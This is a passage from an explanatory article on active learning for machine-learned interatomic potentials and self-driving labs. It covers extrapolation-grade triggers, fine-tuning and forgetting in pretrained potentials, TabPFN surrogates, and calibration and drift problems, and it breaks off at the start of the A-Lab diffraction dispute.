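The numbers *C*<sub>*k*</sub> are the coefficients for building the new features out of those in the active set. Because the energy is a weighted sum of features, the predicted energy is the same combination of the active set's energies. A grade of 1 or less means the model is interpolating, and a higher grade means it is extrapolating.

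A potential with two features might have an active set of (1, 1) and (1, 2). For a new environment (1, 2.5), matching the first feature requires *C*<sub>1</sub> + *C*<sub>2</sub> = 1, and matching the second requires *C*<sub>1</sub> + 2*C*<sub>2</sub> = 2.5. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives *C*<sub>2</sub> = 1.5, so *C*<sub>1</sub> = −0.5 and the grade is 1.5.

The original method runs DFT as soon as an arrangement's grade exceeds a single threshold. Chepkasov and colleagues add that an arrangement with a grade of about 10 or more is too extreme to trust even temporarily. This suggests a rule with two thresholds, here set at 2 and 10.

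| New environment | *C*<sub>1</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub> | Grade | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2.5) | −0.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | Accepts the predicted forces and continues |
| (1, 5) | −3, 4 | 4 | Saves the arrangement for DFT and continues for now |
| (1, 13) | −11, 12 | 12 | Stops, runs DFT and refits before going on |

With a single threshold of 2, it would pause for both of the last two.

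A high grade is dangerous because the coefficients also multiply any errors in the energies of the active examples. If the two energies could each be off by 0.01 eV, the prediction for (1, 2.5) could be off by 0.02 eV and the one for (1, 13) by 0.23 eV. The real error may be larger, because a weighted sum that works near the training data may be the wrong formula far from it.

Suppose the software now runs DFT on (1, 5). That environment replaces (1, 2) in the active set because (1, 2) had the larger coefficient. The grade of (1, 13) falls from 12 to 3, and the grade of (1, 2.5) falls to 0.63, so the model now interpolates at (1, 2.5). The grade depends only on where the examples lie, not on their DFT energies, as with the variance of a Gaussian process with fixed settings.

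The grade roughly indicates the size of the error. In lithium at 300 K, Podryabinkin and Shapeev found that for 95% of arrangements, the typical force error was between 0.04 and 0.22 times the grade, in eV/Å.

### The founding experiments

The main lithium test simulated 128 atoms at the melting temperature. Without retraining the potential during the run, the simulation typically failed after about 15 picoseconds, when two atoms came impossibly close together. Podryabinkin and Shapeev then added a DFT calculation every 100 steps, which raised the typical time to failure to 150 picoseconds but required 1,500 extra calculations. When they used the extrapolation grade as the trigger instead, they covered half a microsecond without failure and needed only about 50 extra calculations.

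This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage. The fixed-interval scheme that inspired the baseline took a sample every 30 steps, which should be more reliable but also require more computation. But Podryabinkin and Shapeev also left out fixed-interval runs that failed in the first five picoseconds, which makes the baseline look better. The gap is so large that neither point seems likely to reverse the result.

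Their one-dimensional example helps explain the gap. They fitted a simple curve to an energy well in two ways. An ordinary fit to typical positions had a smaller average error than the active-learning fit (0.25 against 0.46), but it put a false, low barrier at the edge of the well. A simulated particle would eventually cross that barrier and never return. The active-learning fit used the two most extreme points, so it was less accurate in the middle but kept the particle in the well. A long simulation eventually reaches rare arrangements, where a potential with a low average error can still fail.

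A separate lithium test at 300 K compared the number of DFT calculations and the force errors at different thresholds. The run needed 3,712 calculations with a threshold of 1, 873 with a threshold of 2, and 397 with a threshold of 11. The typical force error barely changed, from 0.015 to 0.016 eV/Å, but the largest error rose from 0.13 eV/Å at thresholds of 1 and 2 to 0.31 eV/Å at 11. Podryabinkin and Shapeev recommend a threshold between 2 and 11.

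Vandermause and colleagues used FLARE to train a potential for silver iodide, a solid in which silver ions flow almost like a liquid above 420 K. Training took place during 15 picoseconds of a 48-atom simulation and required 39 DFT calls. They then converted the potential into a fast lookup table and simulated 10,976 atoms for a nanosecond at each of ten temperatures. Silver began to flow between 400 and 450 K, as in experiments. At lower temperatures, the crystal changed to a structure that had not appeared in the training run, and the shape of this structure agreed only fairly well with the measured one. The lookup table covered the forces but not the uncertainties, so the large runs relied on the training from the small one.

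Jinnouchi and colleagues tested VASP's method on the melting points of aluminium, silicon, germanium, tin and magnesium oxide. The software skipped more than 99% of the DFT calculations during training, which made the training runs over 200 times faster. The finished potentials ran 2,000 to 5,000 times faster than DFT. To check them, the team ran extra DFT calculations on 500 to 1,000 arrangements each from the solid and the liquid, and used the differences to correct the melting points. The corrections for silicon ranged from 22 to 91 K, so the potentials were good but not exact.

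### Steering towards the unfamiliar

None of these triggers can respond to an arrangement that the simulation never visits. Atoms spend most of their time vibrating around stable positions, and a chemical reaction may not happen during a run. Heating the system makes reactions more frequent but also produces distorted arrangements that may be irrelevant at the temperature of interest.

Uncertainty-driven dynamics, which Kulichenko and colleagues published in 2023, adds an artificial term to the potential energy. The software computes this term from the disagreement among a committee of models, and the term pushes the atoms towards arrangements where the disagreement is larger. Metadynamics, an older technique, also pushes a simulation into new arrangements, but a person has to choose which quantity to vary, such as the length of a particular bond. Uncertainty-driven dynamics uses the models'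 disagreement instead.

Chepkasov and colleagues simulated acetylacetone, a small organic molecule in which a proton can jump from one oxygen atom to another. In half a nanosecond at 350 K, the steered simulation produced 90 jumps. An ordinary simulation produced none at the same temperature and 48 at 620 K. The steered run doesn't give the natural jump rate, because the artificial push changes it. Its purpose is to collect training data for a potential that can then be used without the push.

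### Practice in 2026

The three triggers are still in use, but many projects no longer train a potential from scratch. They start from a pretrained one that already covers many elements and use the loop to choose additional data for it.

Other recent work makes the loop cheaper or easier to run. Chepkasov and colleagues describe several examples, though Shapeev is a co-inventor of the extrapolation grade and not a neutral judge of the field:

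- FALCON splits the training data into clusters, each with its own small Gaussian process, and refits only the nearest one. This avoids the steep growth in cost as a single Gaussian process collects data. For water inside a carbon nanotube, training took 38.4 hours, against an estimated 500 days or more for a full DFT simulation.
- AiiDA-TrainsPot automates the whole sequence of DFT, training and exploration. It also compares the committee's disagreement with actual DFT errors as it goes and rescales it to match.
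- Training on cells of one to eight atoms, instead of the usual 54, cut costs by up to a factor of 100 for potassium and sodium-potassium alloys. Such small cells cannot contain a boundary between solid and liquid.
- In simulations of many thousands of atoms, DFT on the whole arrangement is out of the question. The software can instead cut out the unfamiliar region, about 100 atoms, and rebuild it as a small repeating cell. This method dates from 2020, and a 2026 tool called NEPMaker extends it to a popular family of fast potentials.

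Rescaling the committee's disagreement into an estimate of the real error can catch many more bad forces with about the same number of DFT calls. Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, ran DFT on all 302 arrangements taken from a simulation of one water molecule, so they could count how many each trigger accepted with a force error above 0.25 eV/Å. A threshold on the raw committee spread used 72 DFT calls and accepted 70 bad arrangements. Calling DFT at every fourth arrangement used 76 calls and accepted 21. A trigger based on the rescaled spread used 75 calls and accepted none. A stricter threshold on the raw spread also accepted none, but needed 112 calls.

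In this test, a badly scaled uncertainty did worse than a fixed schedule, the reverse of the lithium result. The test was very small, with a single water molecule, and a schedule of one call in four is far more frequent than one in 100. Still, the result suggests that the benefit of an uncertainty trigger depends on the chosen threshold and on how well the uncertainty score tracks the error.

Kang and colleagues also question what a force tolerance guarantees. A force error changes the energy of a system only to the extent that atoms move along it. At a boundary between lithium metal and a battery electrolyte, they started the same structure moving in two directions with the same total kinetic energy. The force error was 11.6% larger in one direction but had 36.1% less effect on the energy.

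### What the software decides and what a person sets

During a run, the software determines whether to accept each set of forces, when to call DFT and which neighbourhoods to keep as training data, and it fits the parameters. Vandermause and colleagues describe this training as fully automatic. That is accurate for each run once it has started, but several settings differed between materials.

| Material | Cutoff for pairs (Å) | Threshold (multiple of noise) | Neighbourhoods added per DFT call | DFT calls | Force error (eV/Å) |
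|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 4.0 | 1 | 1 | 107 | 0.42 |
| Silicon | 6.0 | 1 | 5 | 133 | 0.077 |
| Aluminium oxide | 4.5 | 1 | 30 | 16 | 0.14 |
| Nickel titanium | 4.48 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 0.10 |
| Boron nitride | 5.1 | 1 | 1 | 237 | 0.092 |

The first three columns of numbers are settings, and the last two are results. Vandermause and colleagues doubled the threshold for nickel titanium because its DFT calculations were expensive. They also chose the form of the model case by case. A kernel that compares only pairs of atoms was accurate enough for the gap in the aluminium crystal, and much faster than one that also compares triples. For a single atom moving across an aluminium surface, including triples made the forces considerably more accurate.

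Choosing the other settings takes more knowledge of physics than of machine learning. A person chooses the material, the starting structures, the temperatures, the length of the run and the version of DFT. A good fit cannot correct a poor choice of DFT version. Jinnouchi and colleagues calculated the melting point of silicon with four common versions. After they corrected for fitting errors, the results ranged from 1,172 to 1,825 K, while the measured value is 1,685 K. This range is several times larger than any of the fitting errors they corrected.

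VASP users make the fewest decisions about the machine learning. Its developers fixed the rule the software uses to compute the threshold, as well as the ten-step wait and the usual batch of five calculations. A user who understands the material and the DFT settings could probably run it without knowing how the regression works, and would then be operating a learner rather than designing one.

It is harder to tell when such a loop has stopped working as intended. Lortaraprasert, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2026), in *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?*, found that the highest uncertainty of any atom rises with the number of atoms, even in a material well covered by the model's training data, because a bigger system contains more rare local distortions. They advise against using one threshold for cells of different sizes. A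 chemist who tuned a threshold on 50 atoms and then simulated 5,000 might see many DFT requests and wrongly conclude that the material was doing something new. The requests would point to atoms with real errors, but the chemist would need to know that the flagged structures were the wrong ones to train on. In the paper's tests, training on large cells of this kind barely improved the model, while training on small cells with a missing atom, built to be unfamiliar to the model, helped far more.

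## Pretrained models inside the loop

Many simulation loops now start from general potentials, such as MACE-MP-0 and SevenNet, that were pretrained on large databases of DFT results for known crystals. The loop then only has to find the data needed to correct the potential for one material or one kind of event.

The databases consist mostly of atoms at or near their resting positions, so general potentials tend to underestimate the energy needed to push atoms far out of place. Researchers call this error softening. Chepkasov and colleagues cite tests of three such potentials on magnesium ions moving through crystals. The predicted energy barriers were off by 0.34 to 0.49 eV on average, and more than 90% of the errors were underestimates. Hopping rates depend exponentially on the barrier, so a barrier 0.4 eV too low makes a simulated ion hop about five million times too often at room temperature.

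Because much of this error is systematic, a little data can correct a good part of it. For one compound, a one-parameter correction using a single DFT structure reduced the force error of the CHGNet potential from 0.190 to 0.166 eV/Å. Training the potential further on ten structures reduced the error to 0.124 eV/Å.

### One round of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means continuing the training of a pretrained model on new data. One round of a fine-tuning loop goes as follows:

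1. The software collects DFT results as in a pool-based loop, but simulates with the pretrained potential. It selects arrangements that the model is uncertain about or that together cover the range well.
2. It aligns the model's zero of energy with that of the new DFT results.
3. It adjusts the pretrained weights in small steps to reduce the error on the new results.
4. It tests the new potential and, if necessary, starts another round with it.

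Chepkasov and colleagues needed repeated rounds of fine-tuning to reproduce the energy along the path of a sulfur atom jumping into a neighbouring vacancy in molybdenum disulfide. Three rounds with 600 DFT calculations in total succeeded, but fine-tuning once on 600 arrangements failed, whether the arrangements came from the general potential or from a DFT simulation.

A single round is sometimes enough. For three battery electrolytes, one round with about 200 DFT calculations reduced the error in the lithium diffusion coefficient from 60.8% to 13.2%. Simulations were stable with a potential fine-tuned on just ten arrangements, but still unstable with potentials trained from scratch on 800.

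A mistake in step 2 can ruin the result. Most of the total energy in a DFT calculation comes from inner electrons that don't take part in bonding. MACE potentials therefore store a fixed energy for an isolated atom of each element and predict only the remainder. These stored energies depend on the version of DFT. If nobody has calculated them for the new data, a common shortcut is to fit an average energy per element. That average includes the bond energy, which the pretrained model also predicts, so training starts with the bond energy counted twice.

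*Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models* (Tompa, Varga-Umbrich and colleagues, 2026) compared the shortcut with a method that subtracts the pretrained model's own predictions before fitting the atomic energies. On a dataset of biological molecules, the energy of a carbon atom was off by 7.0 eV with the shortcut and by 0.3 eV with the better method. Potentials for ice were then fine-tuned on 25 structures, using three fine-tuning methods. With the shortcut, simulations failed at 100 K under all three. With the better energies, all three potentials remained stable up to 800 K. The usual error on held-out data had not revealed the problem.

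### What fine-tuning erases

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of what a model learned in pretraining when later training changes its weights. The same weights produce the predictions for gold and copper, so adjusting them to fit gold also changes the predictions for copper. If the new data contain only gold, training does not penalize errors on copper.

Chepkasov and colleagues describe a case in which Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a small MACE potential on gold surfaces. Training on only 40 atomic arrangements reduced the energy error on gold from 14.8 to 4.3 meV per atom (a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt). But it also raised the error on the original bulk crystals from 11 to 302 meV per atom and roughly tripled the error in the surface energies of silver, copper, platinum and iridium. Testing the potential only on gold would not have revealed these increases.

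Fine-tuning can also introduce basic physical errors into a potential. Atoms pushed very close together should repel each other strongly, but a fine-tuned potential may have "holes" where it predicts attraction instead. Tompa and colleagues searched for holes in sodium chloride potentials by relaxing random structures. Plain fine-tuning produced many holes, and more as the training set grew, even though accuracy on the target material improved.

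This is a particular problem for a loop because every round adds training data, so the test error can keep falling while the number of holes rises. The holes caused no visible trouble in the team's simulations at moderate temperatures. Hot or artificially steered simulations, which loops use to reach unfamiliar arrangements, are presumably more likely to encounter them.

### Replay, separate heads and frozen layers

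*Replay* mixes old examples into the new training data. The software minimizes the sum of two errors,

*L* = *L*<sub>new</sub> + *L*<sub>old</sub>

so a change that helps with gold but ruins copper no longer looks like progress. In the tests by Tompa and colleagues, only replay consistently preserved the model's original breadth. After fine-tuning on 19,687 arrangements of organic and biological molecules, plain fine-tuning had raised the error on the original data by orders of magnitude, while replay kept it close to its starting level. Replay doesn't require the original DFT results either. The pretrained model can label a varied set of structures with its own predictions, and this worked almost as well. The main cost is computing time, at about 3 to 15 times that of plain fine-tuning.

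*Separate heads* usually accompany replay. A head is the final part of the network, which turns its internal features into an energy. The old and new data each have their own head but share the rest of the network, so a single output does not have to fit two incompatible versions of DFT. In the gold study, this kept the error on bulk crystals to 27 meV per atom instead of 302. It also made the potential more accurate on the other four metals than it had been before fine-tuning. However, training took about 100 times as long, and the energy error on gold was 2.8 meV per atom, compared with 1.0 for plain fine-tuning.

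*Frozen layers* are parts of the network that stay fixed during fine-tuning. The lower layers describe the surroundings of each atom, and the upper layers turn that description into an energy. Chepkasov and colleagues cite a study of hydrogen reacting on copper in which a potential with frozen lower layers needed only 664 arrangements to match one trained from scratch on all 3,376. This is evidence that freezing saves data, but not that it prevents forgetting. In the search for holes by Tompa and colleagues, freezing everything except the output layers kept the repulsion intact, but freezing only the earliest layers left some of the largest numbers of holes. Freezing all but the output layers therefore protected the old behaviour best, but it leaves the least room to adapt, and in the copper study it was no better than training from scratch when data were scarce.

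### Does fine-tuning need a better supervisor?

Some evidence suggests that it does. Habits from ordinary training can backfire in fine-tuning. Many training programs use weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and therefore, in fine-tuning, away from their pretrained values. Suitable learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment, differed by a factor of about 100 between the methods that Tompa and colleagues tested. The effect of a data selection method can also depend on whether the model is pretrained. For sodium-based electrolytes, adding randomly selected data improved a potential trained from scratch, but fine-tuning on randomly selected data made the pretrained potential worse than it was before.

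Other results suggest that a simple recipe often works. Chepkasov and colleagues tested five pretrained potentials on seven materials, fine-tuning on 2,000 evenly spaced snapshots from a DFT simulation without active selection or protection against forgetting. Fine-tuning greatly improved 34 of the 35 combinations of potential and material, with force errors falling by 81 to 89%. For a single material under familiar conditions, running a well-designed fine-tuning routine may therefore take little more than operating skill.

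Fine-tuning a potential takes more skill if it will be used on more than one system. Tompa and colleagues recommend plain fine-tuning when a potential will only ever simulate one system, and replay when it may be used on others. A chemist can probably say which case applies, but needs to know that the answer affects the training. Software could prompt the user for this, set the learning rate and rerun a fixed set of old structures after every round to detect forgetting, but someone with design skill would have to build that in. Otherwise, the person running the loop needs enough supervisory skill to look for damage that doesn't show up in the error on the new material.

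### Surrogates that learn from examples in their input

Laboratory loops can avoid retraining altogether. A *prior-fitted network* is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of small, artificial prediction problems. The best-known one for tables of data is TabPFN, made by the company Prior Labs. For each problem, the training program invents a relationship between inputs and results, generates a table from it and hides some of the results. The network reads the remaining rows *D* and outputs a probability distribution *q* for each hidden result *y* at input *x*. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of

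−log *q*(*y* | *x*, *D*)

over all the artificial problems. The best possible output is the Bayesian prediction, which weighs every relationship in the training mix by how well it explains the visible rows. The mix of artificial relationships therefore does the work of the kernel and its settings.

The network's weights stay fixed during a campaign. The software gives the network the completed experiments as rows with results and the candidates as rows without them. In one pass, the network returns a prediction and an uncertainty for every candidate. *GIT-BO* (2025) uses TabPFN this way for tables of up to 10,000 rows. When a new result arrives, the software adds a row and runs the network again.

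In the earlier example worked by hand, two results could not settle whether the length scale was 0.5 or 0.1. An ideal network trained on equal numbers of both kinds of curve would average their predictions. At *x* = 0.75, where those predictions are 0.85 and 0.04, the average is 0.45. The expected improvement would be about 0.10 there and 0.11 at *x* = 0.9, so the next experiment would be at 0.9. If the next experiment were instead at 0.75 and returned 0.85, the network would give the smoother curves 77% of the weight, without anyone fitting a length scale.

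### How they compare with refitted Gaussian processes

*Out-of-the-Box Tabular Foundation Models for Bayesian Optimization in Materials Discovery* (2026) tested TabPFN on records of 15 finished laboratory campaigns, two of which had matched a green colour. Each method started with two random candidates and then chose one at a time, receiving the recorded result instead of running a new experiment. The other models included Gaussian processes with seven different kernels, refitted every round. The paper tested every model with five acquisition rules.

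The best overall TabPFN setup for each of the two benchmark collections beat the best Gaussian process setup on ten of the 15 campaigns, lost on one, and showed no clear difference on the other four. This is a good result for a model with no kernel to choose, but Prior Labs took part in the study, and the researchers picked the best setups after seeing the results. That selection probably helped the Gaussian processes more, since they had 35 setups to TabPFN's five. A test of average rank across all the campaigns found no clear difference between the two methods. The study also replayed old records, so it can't show which new data a live loop would have collected.

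TabPFN removes the need to choose a kernel, a decision that can easily go wrong. In the same study, one kernel gave the best Gaussian process results for silver nanoparticles and for perovskites, but the worst in a 3D-printing campaign. In two of the campaigns, the gap between kernels was about as large as the gap between choosing experiments with a model and choosing them at random.

In *Foundation-Model Surrogates Enable Data-Efficient Active Learning for Materials Discovery*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that TabPFN needed the fewest additional evaluations to find the best candidate on eight of ten materials datasets. They report that it needed 52% fewer evaluations on average than a Gaussian process, counting only the datasets where TabPFN won. Its advantage appeared fully only once it had results for 10 to 20% of the candidates, whereas the Prior Labs study found it ahead with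 5%. This threshold may depend on the test, because the two studies used different datasets and starting points, and Hu and colleagues began with the worst-performing materials. Some of their acquisition functions also combined TabPFN's prediction with a Gaussian process's uncertainty, so a loop that uses them still has to refit the Gaussian process.

A weak baseline can exaggerate a pretrained model's advantage. In *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026), the Gaussian process ranked candidates worse than chance on one test function, with a rank correlation of −0.34. TabPFN reached 0.58, but so did a radial basis function network, a much older kind of model. The Gaussian process may have been a poor fit for that function, in which case TabPFN's lead over it is weak evidence that pretraining helps.

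Using a prior-fitted network during a campaign takes mostly operating skill, but the people who set up the loop still choose the acquisition rule and the inputs. In the Prior Labs study, the acquisition rule that worked best for TabPFN across the five materials campaigns overall was the best rule in only two of them. Hu and colleagues found that adding more than 120 chemical descriptors hurt the search for copper alloys but helped the search for metallic glasses. The model's maker trains the weights, while some of the design work stays with the laboratory. A supervisor has fewer ways to correct a bad prediction because the network has no kernel to change.

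### Language models and frozen representations

A language model can also act as a surrogate. The software puts previous results in the prompt and asks the model to predict the candidates' results, without changing the model's weights. *Data-driven active learning approaches for accelerating materials discovery* (2026) describes such models as training-free surrogates that work across fields.

That convenience may reduce performance. *Practical Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Discovery* (Chaudhry, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) compared surrogates on 61 tasks involving proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules. Small neural models that took their inputs from large pretrained scientific models did best, outperforming both Gaussian processes and a language model that predicted from examples in its prompt. The best approach in this comparison therefore still involved training a small surrogate,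 but most of the chemical knowledge came from pretraining.

In simulation, a frozen model can help choose the training data. A pretrained potential turns each arrangement of atoms into a list of internal numbers, its *representation*. The product φ<sup>T</sup>φ′ of two representations measures how similar the arrangements are and can serve as the kernel in the Gaussian process variance formula. The formula doesn't use the DFT results, so the software can choose a whole batch before running DFT on any of it. The potential must still be trained on the chosen data, but choosing the data doesn't require a committee of trained models.

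Chepkasov and colleagues report that two selection methods of this kind, tested on chemical reactions, reached a target energy error in 38% fewer rounds than random selection, and a target force error in 28% fewer. In another study, researchers sorted 274,000 arrangements of titanium and hydrogen by their representations and selected a varied set in a single step. DFT calculations succeeded for 947 of the selected structures. A potential trained on this set had an energy error only about 1 meV per atom higher than that of a potential built over 28 rounds of active learning with 2,077 DFT structures. Designing such a selection takes skill, for example to decide how to weigh energies against forces, but running it takes very little.

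Pretraining does not guarantee that a model suits a new laboratory. Zhang (2026), in *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted*, tested this with ordinary surrogate models (not prior-fitted networks) trained on earlier experiments to predict the size of droplets made in tiny channels. In a pilot analysis, intervals meant to contain 90% of results contained 91% of held-out rows from the original data, but only 55% of results from other published studies.

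Zhang then replayed six public datasets as if each new device, chemical or laboratory were the target of a loop. No statistic computed before the first measurement could establish that an individual prediction was reliable. Updating the old model with each new result worked better, and on a set of difficult targets it needed an average of 5.7 measurements, compared with 11.4 for random choice. Zhang also tested rules that used warning signs to determine when to stop adapting the model, replace it or fully recalibrate it. None of them did better than continuing to update the model, so on these datasets an operator following that one fixed rule would have done as well. A person at the bench might also notice faults, such as a blocked channel, that are not in the data.

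## How the fitted model misleads a loop, and what it takes to notice

A loop can go badly wrong even when every refit finishes without an error message. Some problems would be obvious to a chemist, others take a statistician to notice, and a few would be noticed only by someone who understands how the model learns from its data.

### Uncertainty that fails in unfamiliar places

A model is well calibrated if its errors are about as large as its stated uncertainty, so that about 90% of its 90% intervals contain the true value. Loops depend on calibration most where the model has seen little data, because the uncertainty there determines whether the loop runs another experiment or DFT calculation. Chepkasov and colleagues conclude that this is often where the estimates are least reliable. They find no method of estimating uncertainty that works best for every model and application, and they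 cite several recent comparisons in which the disagreement within a committee of models tracked the true error only weakly.

The models in a committee can all be wrong in the same way. *Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ryu, Jung and colleagues, 2026) points out that disagreement only flags errors on which the models differ. Suppose four potentials predict forces of 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01 eV/Å, and DFT gives 1.40. The standard deviation of the predictions is 0.007 eV/Å, but their mean is off by 0.40. This can easily happen when every model was trained on one version of DFT and the user needs the results of another.

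Combining the uncertainties of individual atoms into one number can also hide a problem. Lortaraprasert and colleagues found that the average over all atoms stops revealing a missing atom as the simulated cell grows. Suppose the gap gives 12 atoms an uncertainty of 10, while every other atom has an uncertainty of 1. The average is 2.08 in a cell of 100 atoms but only 1.01 in a cell of 10,000. Taking the most uncertain atom avoids this dilution but brings back the upward bias in large cells. The team also tried percentiles, which lie between the average and the maximum, and a trained correction for cell size. Neither removed the bias in every system they tested.

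To check calibration, someone can run DFT on a sample of the arrangements the software accepted and count how many errors fall within the stated intervals. If intervals meant to cover 90% of cases cover only 60%, they can multiply the interval widths by a factor to widen them. This takes basic statistics and no knowledge of neural networks.

Multiplying the committee's spread does little to account for errors that all its members share. Tripling a spread of 0.007 gives 0.021, still far below the error of 0.40. To fix this, a person needs to know enough about model training to recognize that the members agree because they share training data, and then choose a different kind of uncertainty estimate.

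### Data that the model chose itself

A loop uses its model to choose the data that look most informative, so those data are not a fair sample of the situations in which people will use the model. Chepkasov and colleagues call this active-learning bias. It can make a model look better than it is, because the model is usually tested on a held-out part of the collected data, which was selected in the same way.

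A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of test data matters. Suppose a simulation spends 99% of its time in ordinary arrangements and 1% in strained ones, while an active-learning loop collects equal numbers of each. Two potentials have the following force errors in eV/Å.

| Training data | Ordinary arrangements | Strained arrangements | Average over the simulation | Average over the loop's own data |
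|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.023 | 0.16 |
| Chosen by the loop | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.041 | 0.07 |

The second potential looks more than twice as good as the first when tested on the loop's own data, but its average error over the real simulation is almost twice as large. It may still be the better choice for a long run that would otherwise crash in a strained arrangement, as in the lithium simulations, but not for a property that depends on ordinary vibrations.

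Random sampling has also beaten active learning in practice, including in at least one case that Chepkasov and colleagues cite from the training of interatomic potentials. They blame selection rules based only on how informative the data are, which pick extreme or distorted atomic arrangements with little relevance to the task. They advise treating any reported saving in DFT calculations as a gain on the tested task, not as evidence that the data are complete or will serve another purpose. The field has no standard way to show that active learning beats a well-chosen random baseline.

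The simplest remedy is a second test set chosen without using any model. The software draws arrangements at random from the simulation of interest, runs DFT on them and never trains on the results. Other remedies change how the training arrangements are selected. Replica exchange nested sampling, for example, picks arrangements that are representative of the material at the temperatures and pressures of interest. For silicon, it started from a pool of 480 arrangements and matched the accuracy achieved with a hand-curated database of 2,475.

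Pollsters face the same problem when only people with strong opinions answer the phone. To recognize it in a loop, a chemist needs to understand sampling, and may well do so without having trained a model. But a chemist who sees only a low test error has no obvious reason to ask how the software chose the test data.

### A low test error with the wrong physics

Even a fair test set can miss rare events. In a study described by Chepkasov and colleagues, neural-network potentials tested on 112 bulk materials from NOMAD, a database of materials calculations, had very small test errors, below 1 meV per atom for energies and below 0.01 eV/Å for forces. Yet for roughly 9% of the materials, about ten, the potentials got rare events qualitatively wrong.

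There were two kinds of error, both involving local energy minima, the arrangements in which atoms tend to settle. In copper iodide, the potential had no minimum for a defect that can form spontaneously and persist. In silver gallium selenide, the potential had a false minimum, where simulated atoms could settle into an unphysical structure.

Neither a missing minimum nor a false one changes the average error much, because the test data contain few or no examples of the arrangements in question. A missing minimum is harder for an on-the-fly loop to find, because the potential does not hold the atoms near the defect. The simulation does reach a false minimum, and the loop can detect the error if the uncertainty there is high enough.

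The researchers repaired both potentials with a new acquisition function, which changed how the loop chose its data. It favoured arrangements with uncertain predictions but penalized those with extremely high predicted energies, since uncertainty alone would push the search towards atoms crushed together. After about 300 to 330 additional DFT calculations, both errors were gone. The potentials' phonon lifetimes (how long vibrations last in the crystal, which affects how well it conducts heat) then also agreed with simulations run entirely in DFT.

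Chepkasov and colleagues describe how two potentials can give the same forces and total energy but divide that energy differently among the atoms. This is usually harmless, because nobody can measure an atom's share. But one method of calculating thermal conductivity uses those shares, and it can fail completely in materials whose atoms move far from their resting positions.

Noticing such errors mostly takes knowledge of the material. Someone has to suspect that a defect matters, or calculate a property such as the phonon lifetime and compare it with a trusted value. Repairing the potential takes more skill with the model, because the obvious fix, collecting more data of the same kind, would leave the rare event just as rare in the training data.

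### A wrong kernel, a wrong noise level or a drifting instrument

In a laboratory loop that uses a Gaussian process, these three faults can look alike, since each can make new results land far from the predictions. One statistic measures this. The software records its prediction μ and uncertainty σ before each experiment, and afterwards computes

*z* = (*y* − μ) / √(σ² + *s*²)

where *s*² is again the noise variance. If the model is right, about 95% of these values lie between −2 and 2, and about a third lie outside −1 to 1.

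*Kernel.* A length scale that is too long makes the model apply each result to points too far from where it was measured. Its uncertainty then shrinks over a wide area after a few experiments, so the loop stops exploring. In the two-experiment example worked by hand, the model with a length scale of 0.5 predicted a yield of 0.85 at *x* = 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.42. A true yield of 0 there would give *z* = −2.0. With a length scale of 0.1, the prediction was 0.04 with a standard deviation of 1.00, so the same result would give *z* = −0.04.

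A length scale that is too short is harder to notice. The model treats almost every recipe as unrelated to the others, so its uncertainty stays high and results rarely fall outside its predicted range. The values of *z* are too small, and the search is little better than random. Wakabayashi and Otsuka list the opposite problem, settling too early in a poor region, among the common difficulties of real campaigns. They suggest acquisition functions that give more weight to exploration and settings for the prior that adapt during the campaign. Counting the values of *z* takes statistics, but tracing a bad count to the length scale and knowing which way to change it takes some understanding of the fit.

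*Noise level.* Suppose a recipe returns a scaled yield of 1.5 on the first try and 0.9 on the second. With *s*² fixed at 0.001, that difference of 0.6 is about 13 standard deviations and should practically never happen. With *s*² at 0.1, it is 1.3 standard deviations, which is quite ordinary. At the lower setting, the model would have fitted the lucky 1.5 almost exactly, and the loop would have tried similar recipes next. If *s*² is too high, the model treats real improvements as scatter.

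Repeating a recipe exposes the fault directly. Wakabayashi and Otsuka note that an optimizer will sometimes propose a repeat by itself, but some teams forbid repeats so that every run tests something new. Any experimental scientist would think of repeating a measurement, so this check takes ordinary laboratory statistics.

Suppose a plate reader's signal drifts down by 0.01 with every experiment. After 40 experiments, the same recipe scores 0.4 lower than it did at the start. A standard Gaussian process has no variable for time, so it attributes the decline to the recipes.

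Closed loops are especially vulnerable to drift because they do not run their experiments in random order. An optimizing loop tends to test its most promising recipes late, when the reader has drifted furthest, and may therefore abandon a good region. The model's noise term does not help much, because it assumes independent errors that average to zero, while drift shifts every late reading in the same direction.

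Laboratories can detect drift by measuring the same control sample regularly, for example after every tenth experiment. In this example the control would fall by 0.1 each time. The team could then recalibrate the reader, correct the earlier results or give the model the time of each experiment as an extra input. The green dye campaign included something close to a control by accident, when the recipe that had made the target colour produced a colour 3.6 units away from it. A team needs to know its instrument to decide whether a gap like that comes from drift, evaporation or uneven lighting.

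### When software misreads the measurement: the A-Lab

If an instrument's software misidentifies a substance, the surrogate model's noise term can't correct the error. The software may make the same mistake every time, and the model will fit the wrong answers as well as it would fit the right ones. The best-documented dispute about this concerns the A-Lab, a powder-making laboratory in Berkeley.

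*Nature* published the original claim in November 2023 in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023). According to Chemistry World (2024), the team reported that the laboratory ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted, a success rate of 71%.

The claim rested on automatic readings of X-ray diffraction patterns. A crystal scatters X-rays into a series of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how its atoms are arranged. To test whether a powder contains a certain compound, a chemist uses Rietveld refinement, which calculates the pattern a proposed structure would give and adjusts the structure's details until the calculated pattern fits the measured one.

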